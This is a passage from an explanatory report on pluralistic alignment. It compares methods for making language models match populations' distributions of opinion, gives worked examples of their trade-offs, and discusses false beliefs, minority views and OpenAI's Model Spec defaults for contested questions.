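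When 18 moderators specified juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original labelling had, which changed 14% of the verdicts. The moderators were choosing whose judgement should count and had no population to match. The program still gives a single verdict, so jurors in the minority may have no effect on it. Gordon and colleagues modelled individuals so that no group would appear to have only one opinion. The first version of the idea for language models used whole communities instead.

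### Modular Pluralism

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B on six collections of news articles and social media posts with left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning views. Each of these community models generates a comment on the question. The method then prompts a larger model with the question and one comment at a time, and uses its answer-token probabilities as that community's distribution. The final prediction is a weighted average of the six distributions. The method requires text from each community and access to the larger model's probabilities, but no survey answers.

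The weights could be, for example, the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States. By default, Feng and colleagues gave every community the same weight. They tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, and the table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance from each country's answers. In the third column of figures, the larger model saw only the comment from the community it rated most relevant.

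| Model | Country named in prompt | Prompt asks for diverse values | One community | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.329 | 0.317 | 0.295 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 0.322 | 0.337 | 0.352 | 0.286 |
| davinci-002 | 0.360 | 0.335 | 0.345 | 0.274 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.316 |

These results show that comments from several communities help, but they don't test combining predictions by population share. The same six communities, whose texts were mostly American or Western, were used for every country. Of the seven countries reported separately, results improved most for the United States (25.8%) and least for Nigeria (9.3%). Adding a seventh model trained on descriptions of African culture reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7% on average, and adding one trained on descriptions of Asian culture reduced it for Japan and India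 by 5.2%.

Averaging six distributions also spreads out the probability, whether or not the comments represent anyone's views. On OpinionQA, the method raised the average entropy of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers from 0.40 to 0.71, which probably explains part of that model's improvement. Higher entropy can't explain all of the method's gains, because davinci-002's match to GlobalOpinionQA improved even though its entropy barely changed.

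Nelson Jo objects in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that the method assumes each community model represents its community well, an assumption that is hard to test. A model trained on conservative news, for instance, learns what conservative outlets publish, but their readers may be much more divided.

### How a mixture can hide missing views

Suppose group A makes up 60% of a population and splits 70–30 in favour of a proposal, while group B makes up 40% and splits 20–80. Overall support is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. If each group's model predicts only the group's majority view, then everyone in A is predicted to support the proposal and everyone in B to oppose it, so the combined prediction is 60% support.

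The total is only 10 points too high, but the group predictions leave out the views of the 30% of A who disagree and the 20% of B who agree. These dissenters make up 18% and 8% of the population, or 26% together. The error in the total is smaller because the errors for A and B partly cancel out.

With slightly different figures, the errors cancel completely. If A splits 80–20 and B splits 30–70, the true total and the mixture are both 60%, even though 24% of the population disagrees with the majority of their own group.

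A view that is not the most common one in any group is left out entirely. If 8% of every group thinks the EU is doing a very bad job on climate change, a mixture of each group's most common view never gives that answer, however accurate the weights are. Dividing the population into smaller groups helps only if the view is the most common one in at least one of them.

### Evidence that models flatten groups

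Real models do reduce the variety within groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people in the United States. They covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, including combinations such as Black women. The questions included what it is like to have the identity in American society today, opinions on political topics such as immigration, and whether a message is toxic. For each identity and question, they collected about 100 free-text answers from people with that identity and about 100 from each model told to speak from that perspective.

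They measured variety by the share of words and word pairs that were rare in the other answers, the average distance in meaning between answers, the total variance in meaning, and the number of categories covered on a five-point scale. The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every identity on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five categories in 100 answers.

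Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame the cross-entropy loss for rewarding likely answers, but that loss is lowest when the model's predicted distribution matches the one in its training data, so it can't explain the reduced variety alone. Online text also rarely identifies its author's background, so a model has little chance to learn how opinions vary within a group. All four models had gone through later training stages, so the experiment can't show which stage reduced the variety.

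Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. At 1.4, GPT-4 produced as many rare words and word pairs as people did, but only because its text had become incoherent. It still fell short on the other three measures.

A model's prediction for a group can also be centred on the wrong views. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it. On the political questions, the models' answers for non-binary people were significantly closer to these imitated answers than to non-binary people's own in 32 of 48 comparisons. Replacing labels such as "Black man" with names common in the group often moved the models' answers closer to those of Black participants, though not in every model.

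The models in this study date from 2023, but the 2026 tests by Jang and colleagues and by Grief-Albert and colleagues found similar problems in later models, including exaggerated differences between groups and personas that never varied their answers. The two-group example shows how flattening can exaggerate differences. When each group's model gives only that group's majority view, the gap between A and B grows from 50 points to 100.

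### Several perspectives in each group

A team at Amazon tried to keep the variety within groups by generating several perspectives for each group. Their method, *Demographic Pluralism*, uses public population statistics and requires no survey answers or fine-tuning.

For each question and country, a language model selects the relevant attributes. Age and gender are always included, and the model can add education, religion or ethnicity. The program lists every combination of attributes and estimates its population share by multiplying the shares of the individual attributes. For example, for a question about Germany's influence in the EU, the estimated share for Belgian Christian men aged 15 to 64 with higher education is 11.2%. A language model then removes combinations it classes as implausible.

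Next, Mistral-7B writes a short persona for each remaining group and several opinions that such a person might hold. For example, the Belgian man might think that Germany has too much influence or that its influence is about right. The model under test answers the survey question once for each opinion. The program averages the resulting distributions within each group and then across groups. Questions involve 32 groups and 88 opinions on average, but half involve 16 groups or fewer.

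The team tested four open models on 28,763 combinations of country and question from GlobalOpinionQA, covering 131 countries. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance.

| Model | Country named in prompt | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism, population weights | Demographic Pluralism, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
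| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

To check the group predictions as well as the national totals, the team used individual survey responses to calculate real answer shares for 79% of the groups. With Qwen2.5-7B and equal weights, using several perspectives instead of one reduced the average distance from 0.381 to 0.267 for groups and from 0.314 to 0.211 for whole countries. This is good evidence that the method improves the group predictions themselves. Some of the remaining error for groups is probably sampling noise, since dividing a national survey of 1,000 people among 32 groups leaves about 30 people in each.

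The test settings may exaggerate the benefit of several perspectives. The team reports using a temperature of 0.1 for the answer probabilities, which turns a 60–40 split into about 98–2. A group with one perspective then has nearly all its probability on one answer, so almost any variety has to come from adding perspectives. At a temperature of 1, one perspective would probably have done better.

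More perspectives also don't guarantee the right proportions. Every perspective in a group counts equally, because nobody knows how common each one is. If the model writes one opinion for a proposal and one against, the group's predicted split is about 50–50 whatever its members think. The table shows the earlier example with equal weights for the perspectives within each group and for the groups themselves.

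| Prediction | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Majority views, population weights | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Majority views, equal weights | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Two opposed perspectives per group | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last two methods get the total exactly right but both groups wrong. Errors in group predictions may help explain why equal weights beat population weights for all four models on GlobalOpinionQA. The team found larger errors for larger groups, and equal weights reduce the influence of those errors. With accurate group predictions, equal weights would do worse, turning the true 50% in the example into 45%.

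Small groups can disappear before the model writes any opinions. The plausibility filter removed 49% of the attribute combinations that had an estimated share above zero. In the Belgian example, the remaining groups include no Muslims with higher education and no Muslims aged 65 or over. The estimated shares can also be wrong, because multiplying the shares of individual attributes treats those attributes as unrelated. If 5% of a country belongs to an ethnic minority and the same 5% are the only followers of a religion, the estimate for the group is 0.25% instead of 5%. One suggested way to save computation is to generate only the perspectives with the largest population weights. Accuracy levels off at about 20 to 30 perspectives, but this shortcut drops the smallest groups first.

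The team also compared Demographic Pluralism with fine-tuning on answer shares, using Cao and colleagues' approach and testing on new questions. Fine-tuned Mistral-7B had the lowest distance of any model, at 0.217, compared with 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism. Demographic Pluralism did better for the other three models. Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.539, worse than the 0.394 it scored without training, so that run may have gone wrong. These results don't justify ruling out fine-tuning when survey answers are available.

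### Weights fitted to survey answers

In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) create a varied pool of simulated respondents, then use real survey answers instead of population shares to learn how much weight to give each one.

First, a language model writes up to 300 profiles using attributes such as political ideology and cognitive biases. A simulated respondent based on each profile answers the training questions, and the program measures how varied the answers are. It then requests more profiles of the kinds that produced the most variety, and others aimed at questions on which nearly all respondents agreed. This stage uses no human answers.

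The second stage chooses the weights w_j that minimise

Σ_i Σ_k (r_ik − Σ_j w_j d_j,ik)² + α Σ_j |w_j|

where r_ik is the share of people who gave answer k to question i, and d_j,ik is 1 if simulated respondent j gave that answer and 0 otherwise. The last term, whose strength is α, pushes many weights to zero and leaves a small set of respondents. A further penalty keeps the predicted shares for each question close to a total of one. A weight of 0.1 doesn't mean that 10% of people resemble that respondent, because the procedure chooses the weights only to fit the survey totals.

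The method needs a population's answer shares for some of a survey's questions, but no data on individuals. Wang, Khoo and Wang tested it on 14 Pew surveys, holding out 15% of the questions in each. The average squared error was 0.014, compared with 0.025 for profiles that a language model wrote from the survey topic alone and 0.029 for personas based on the US census. All three pools were weighted the same way, so the difference comes from the choice of respondents. An error of 0.014 corresponds to about 12 percentage points per answer, which is more than the share of many minority views.

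The weights matter more than the profiles. In one survey, giving every simulated respondent equal weight raised the squared error from 0.0087 to 0.0332, which is a rise from about 9 percentage points to 18 after taking the square root. The unweighted pool was varied, but not in the same way as the public.

The penalty on weights could remove a respondent who represents a small minority, since removing that respondent adds little to the squared error. In simulations, the method recovered profiles with low weights when it had enough questions. But those simulated populations consisted of the same kind of artificial respondents, and real people may hold combinations of views that no profile in the pool has.

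The Amazon team's comparison was less favourable to this method. On new questions in 19 countries, the method's Jensen-Shannon distance ranged from 0.290 to 0.360 across the four open models, compared with 0.265 to 0.291 for Demographic Pluralism. Wang, Khoo and Wang had used the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash for most of their tests and found smaller models did worse.

They also tested whether simulated respondents have to come from the population they represent. They took a pool created for the United States, reweighted it to fit Hong Kong's answers to some questions, and used it to predict answers to others. On average, its predictions were more accurate than those from a pool created for Hong Kong, probably because the American pool was more varied. But the Hong Kong pool was more often the better predictor on questions where the two publics differed most. A developer who chose the pool with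 the lower average error would tend to get worse predictions of Hong Kong's most distinctive views.

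## Deciding whether the model should match the population at all

A model that exactly matches a population's distribution of views can still be wrong for a product. It will sometimes give users prejudiced or false answers because some people in the population believe them, and a different training target may serve a minority better.

### Three policies for a population split 90 to 10

Suppose 90% of a population holds one view and 10% holds an incompatible one, and the model can't tell which group a user belongs to. Each reply states one view and satisfies the users who share it.

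| Policy | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Proportional | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the model states the majority view with probability q, average satisfaction is

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

The average rises with q, so the majority-only policy has the highest average. Equal shares give the worse-off group its best result, because moving q away from 50% in either direction leaves one group below 50%.

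Proportional matching is best on neither measure. It maximises the average logarithm of satisfaction, 0.9 ln q + 0.1 ln(1 − q), which is the cross-entropy loss from survey training with its sign reversed. The logarithm measures a change relative to what a group already has. Moving from 90–10 to 89–11 raises the minority's satisfaction by a tenth and lowers the majority's by about a ninetieth. Since the majority is nine times as large, the two changes almost cancel in the average.

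The case for each policy depends on whether the same people are always in the minority. If everyone is in the minority on a random tenth of questions, each person gets a satisfying answer 90% of the time under majority only, 82% under proportional matching and 50% under equal shares, so everyone is better off with majority only. But if the minority is always the same tenth of the population, such as a religious group that dissents on all 100 questions about family life, a model trained under majority only never states the group's view. Under proportional matching, the model states it in about 10 answers and the majority's view in the other 90.

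Proportional matching also gives every person the same influence over the answers. Equal shares give each member of the minority nine times the influence of a member of the majority, which is hard to defend unless the minority has a special claim, such as being the people a decision mainly affects.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take the side of the group that fares worst. They borrow the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which judges a decision by how it leaves the worst-off. Their policy maximises

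min_u E_π[r_u(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_u is the reward model for group u, and the minimum picks out the group with the lowest average reward.

The method first sorts raters into groups, and developers choose how many. It assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best explains that rater's choices, refits each reward model to its own raters, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. At each step of policy training, it then finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward.

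In the 90–10 example, if each group's reward is 1 for an answer that states its view and 0 otherwise, training with no KL penalty gives the two views equal shares. If the reference model starts at 90–10, a penalty with β = 1 limits the minority view's share to 23%, but any β below about 0.46 still produces a 50–50 split.

Compared with proportional matching, each member of the minority gains 40 percentage points of satisfaction and each member of the majority loses 40, so the average drops from 82% to 50%. With no penalty, a minority would get half the answers however small it was. For a minority of 1%, average satisfaction would fall from 98% under proportional matching to 50%.

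Giving the groups' rewards equal weight does not necessarily give their views equal shares of the answers. *MPO* (2025) contrasts max-min training with multi-objective RLHF, in which developers assign the rewards weights that add up to one. With a weight of 0.5 each, the total reward in the 90–10 example is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 whatever q is. Changing the shares therefore doesn't change the reward, and the KL penalty keeps the policy at the reference model's shares. Developers who want equal shares have to set them as a target for the answers.

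Max-min training also depends heavily on how developers define the groups. The table shows its result for the same 90–10 population, with no KL penalty.

| How the groups are drawn | Share of answers that state a minority view |
|---|---|
| One group for each view | 50% |
| The majority split into two groups with the same view | 50% |
| The minority split into two groups with different views | 67% |
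| Age groups, each divided 90–10 | 0% |

In the last row, every age group has the same average satisfaction, 0.1 + 0.8q, so the majority-only policy is best for the worst-off group. The method is meant to protect minorities, but it doesn't help this one because the minority is not a majority in any of the groups. In the third row, the majority loses another 17 points because of a small disagreement within the minority. The method does resist one kind of manipulation, since the majority gains nothing from being divided into more groups with the same view.

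Rewards are also hard to compare between groups. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, only differences between scores affect the predicted preferences, so adding 1 to all of the minority's scores would fit the comparisons equally well. The minority's average reward would then be 2 − q and the majority's would be q. The majority would be the worst-off group at every q below 1, so the policy would always give the majority's view. Developers therefore have to decide which scores mean that two groups are equally badly served, because pairwise comparisons don't contain that information.

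### What the max-min experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested GPT-2 on film reviews, using simulated data in which 80% of raters preferred positive text and 20% preferred short text. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. Max-min training could satisfy both groups because their preferences were compatible, but no single verdict on the EU's climate record can satisfy people who disagree about it.

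In a larger test, they trained Tulu2-7B, an open model, on three pairs of groups with contrasting preferences. GPT-4 simulated the raters. When the majority had ten times as many raters as the minority, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, judging by each group's preferences.

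| Test | Group | One reward model, 10:1 data | One reward model, 1:1 data | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | Majority | 55.1% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| First pair | Minority | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Second pair | Majority | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| Second pair | Minority | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Third pair | Majority | 56.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Third pair | Minority | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

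Training with one reward model on data that favored the majority 10:1 left all three minority groups worse off than no training. Max-min training raised their win rates by 10 to 15 points, apparently without hurting the majority.

However, this comparison overstates the method's benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted the two reward models using 30 simulated raters from each group, so the fairer baseline is the single reward model trained on 1:1 data. Compared with that baseline, the minorities gained 8, 2 and 3 points. The test used only 50 instructions. With one comparison per instruction, the standard error of a win rate would be about 7 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The program sorted the raters correctly, but the two groups were the same size, so the test did not show that it can find a minority that makes up a tenth of the raters.

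The majority probably shows no loss because of the measure used, a win rate against the original model, which can rise for both groups at once if the answers get better overall. In the 90–10 example, by contrast, a reply that pleases one group always displeases the other.

### Common views that are harmful

Suppose 30% of a country believes that men make better business executives than women. Developers could remove this view under any of the three policies, but plain proportional matching requires them to keep it. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in *Position* and suggest first defining a window of reasonable answers, as Overton pluralism does, then matching the population only within it.

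It is hard to define which answers count as "reasonable". Under one definition, an answer qualifies if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A prejudice that 30% of people share meets the second criterion, so developers can exclude it only by adding their own restrictions, which the definition allows, for example on safety grounds.

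A popularity test can also remove views that should stay. Sorensen and colleagues suggest one such test, which uses polling and a minimum level of support. On the climate question, a 10% minimum would remove "very good" (6%) and "very bad" (8%), though neither is harmful. If pollsters ask people which views are reasonable instead of which ones they hold, a majority could exclude a minority's view, reducing it from its true share to zero.

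With the filter, the dispute is therefore about who sets the limits rather than about the shares. Expert judges could set them, but Sorensen and colleagues doubt that this would scale to the number of questions people ask. Ratto and colleagues also accept that some views should stay out, but they want systems to state which claims they have excluded and why, and to record whether the decision came from a policy, an expert authority or a human reviewer. A group could then see that the developers had removed its view and object, but the developers would still have to decide whom to believe.

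Filtering out a view also changes the shares of the views that remain. If a population splits 60%, 30% and 10% across three views and the developers remove the 30% view, rescaling raises the other two to 86% and 14%. The model's answers then overstate support for both. A developer could instead have the model decline to answer in 30% of cases, which keeps the other shares accurate but is a strange way to treat a user who asked an ordinary question.

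### Popular belief as a guide to the truth

False beliefs are a harder problem for proportional matching, because the model can mislead people on matters where the evidence is clear. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) use the example of the shape of the Earth. Based on a 2022 survey of American adults, they put the shares at 80% round, 10% flat and 10% not sure. A model that matched these shares would confidently tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat.

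Most of the people the model misleads did not already hold the false belief. Of 1,000 users drawn from this population, the model would tell 100 that the Earth is flat, and about 80 of those would previously have thought it was round. It would also correct 80 of the 100 people who thought it was flat. If everyone believed what the model told them, each view would remain as common as before, whereas a model that always gave the right answer would eliminate the false belief.

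Wagner and Abend trace the problem to confusing the share of people who believe a claim with the probability that it is true. That probability depends on the evidence, so a model with access to the evidence should not give a flat Earth a 10% chance just because 10% of the public believes in it. Wagner and Abend also find this confusion in research on annotation, where some authors call a model well calibrated if its probabilities match the share of annotators who chose each label. If 30% of annotators misread a sentence and a model gives their label a probability of 30%, the model has matched the annotators, but that figure does not measure how likely the label is to be correct.

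They extend the criticism to the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, which compares models with the spread of human answers. The criticism is less convincing there because many of the questions ask about opinions or reading tastes, and the researchers want to know how the answers are spread. A simulated survey about the shape of the Earth would also be wrong if it left out the 10% who hold the minority view.

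Many questions fall between these cases. How good a job the EU does on climate change calls for a judgement, but people base that judgement partly on beliefs about emissions, and some of those beliefs are false. Proportional matching reproduces both the judgements and the errors, and we can't separate them by looking at the share of people who gave each answer. *Position* counts an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. The second criterion doesn't rule out these errors, because nearly everyone can be wrong.

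### One user sees one answer

Wagner and Abend's second objection applies even when every view is legitimate. Someone who asks a matching model a question gets one view, stated as if it were the model's own, with no sign that others exist. The spread of opinion appears only across many conversations. In the 90–10 example, a user would have to ask 29 separate times to have a 95% chance of seeing the minority's answer.

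Two users who compared their replies would find different views 18% of the time. They would have no way to know that the difference was deliberate, and might well conclude that the model was unreliable. Sorensen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave confident but inconsistent advice and influenced users' judgements. Choosing views at random could therefore push users in different directions for reasons unrelated to their circumstances.

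Sampling can counter the homogenising of beliefs that worried Durmus and colleagues, even if nobody sees the full range of views. If a million people consult a model that gives proportional answers, about 100,000 of them will hear the view of a 10% minority. This benefits the population, but each of those 100,000 people still gets a one-sided answer.

Wagner and Abend prefer a reply that reports the split. On the flat-Earth question, the reply would be that most people believe the Earth is round and that a sizeable minority thinks otherwise despite the scientific evidence. This tells every user that people disagree and which side the evidence favours. It also reduces the risk of false balance, where a fringe view gets as much space as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues likewise suggest stating how much support each view has, but warn that models in 2024 struggled to do so.

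Reporting how a population's views are split requires the same survey data as training the model to match that split, and the estimates for small groups are just as noisy. But errors are easier to detect in a reported figure, because a user can check the claim that 4% of people hold a view but can't tell from a single sampled answer that the model gives that view half its true share.

### When measured opinion reflects unequal power

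Survey weights can correct for who answered a questionnaire, but not for the unequal conditions in which people form opinions. Ratto and colleagues argue that because some groups have more money, education and authority than others, copying the population's shares of opinion may reproduce existing exclusions while appearing neutral.

Ratto and colleagues draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described social life as a set of fields, such as medicine or law, in which people hold unequal positions and compete over what counts as valid knowledge. On this account, a hospital director has more power than a patient to decide which complaints count as medical problems, so the two are not equal data points. Ratto and colleagues propose weighting views by position as well as by how common they are, based on factors such as expertise, equity and institutional role.

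Giving a group more weight than its share of the population can change the distribution the model is trained to match. In a hypothetical city planning car-free streets, residents with limited mobility are 5% of the population, and 80% of them oppose the plan, compared with 30% of everyone else. Proportional matching puts opposition at 32.5%. If the developers decide that residents with limited mobility should count for 25%, because the plan affects them most, opposition rises to 42.5%. The extra 10 points come entirely from the choice of weight.

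Ratto and colleagues offer no rule for choosing that weight, and their paper is conceptual, with no experiments. Their criteria can also conflict, since weighting by expertise might favour the city's transport planners while weighting by equity might favour the residents whom the planners overlooked. Letting developers choose the weights carries a further risk. Counting everyone once protects against the powerful, and a company that sets the weights for millions of users has more power over public opinion than most of the groups it might want to restrain.

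Their best suggestion is to show users the choice. A system could list the populations and sources it used, let users select a different population, or show how the answer would change under other weights. For the car-free streets, it could report 32.5% among all residents and 80% among those with limited mobility. A single sampled answer cannot include that information, so this objection is also a reason to report views rather than sample them.

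### Which uses suit proportional matching

Matching the population is best suited to survey simulation, because no member of the public takes the output as advice. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest using it to study the internet as a cultural artefact, in which case the right population is the people who write online.

Creative work needs variety, but seldom in proportion to public opinion. Wagner and Abend treat story writing as a case where a model's output should follow the distribution of human writing. That suits someone who wants one natural-sounding story, but a user who asks for five plot ideas usually wants five different ones. If 90% of human stories use one kind of plot and 10% use another, five independent draws from that distribution will all be of the common kind 59% of the time.

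Matching the population is a poor fit for advice, because the right answer depends on the person who asks. Ratto and colleagues give the example of someone with worsening chronic pain whose specialist appointment is six weeks away and who can't afford more time off work. Knowing what share of the public would tell this person to wait is of little use. A good reply would consider the symptoms, the cost of missing work and the clinic's rules for urgent cases, and would put the medical risk first if there were signs of harm. On moral dilemmas, where a user may want to know what others think, the model can describe the main views and how common they are.

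If a factual question has a known answer, the model should give it. If the evidence is incomplete, the model should express its own uncertainty rather than reproduce the split in public opinion, which is a poor substitute.

Expressing a single view sampled from the population does the most harm on contested political questions, although matching is also most tempting there because there may be no correct answer and every group has a stake. A model that matched an evenly divided electorate would back one side in half of its conversations and the other in the rest. Nearly every user would find it partisan, even though it would look balanced to an auditor who read thousands of replies. The model can avoid this by covering the main views in one reply, with their level of support where surveys exist.

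### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's published policy on contested questions is closer to that last approach than to sampling. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules in an earlier edition. They include "assume an objective point of view" and "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", as well as rules against lying and sycophancy.

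Both rules on viewpoint are defaults that users can override. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) uses political debate to explain why it writes defaults. Staying neutral on politics can conflict with helping a user explore ideas freely, and a model that had to resolve this conflict anew each time would be less predictable. A model that follows these rules would stay neutral unless asked to argue a side. This resembles steerable pluralism with a neutral starting point. It conflicts with proportional sampling, under which the model would take a randomly chosen side without being asked.

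OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. None of the listed changes would have models express views in proportion to how many people hold them. The latest update, on August 18, 2026, clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which suggests that it should not repeat common mistakes as often as the public makes them.

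OpenAI uses public opinion as advice on the rules for its models. It ran pilot studies for an earlier version of the rules in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, though it said these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The September 2025 update also included changes based on public input. A minority that took part could influence what counts as objective, but its share of the participants wouldn't determine how often the model states that minority's view.

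Who sets the limits is still an open question. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* calls OpenAI "either naive or disingenuous" for implying that important context can be separated from controversy. People with different politics will disagree about which facts a neutral answer must include, just as they would about which views belong in a window of reasonable answers.

These documents describe what OpenAI intends, and OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 edition that its production models do not yet fully follow them. They also allow proportional matching in polling, the use that suits it best, because businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override many of the defaults. A polling company could instruct a model to answer as a randomly chosen member of the public, but the test of GPT-4o by Jang and colleagues suggests that the model might not produce the right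 share of each answer.
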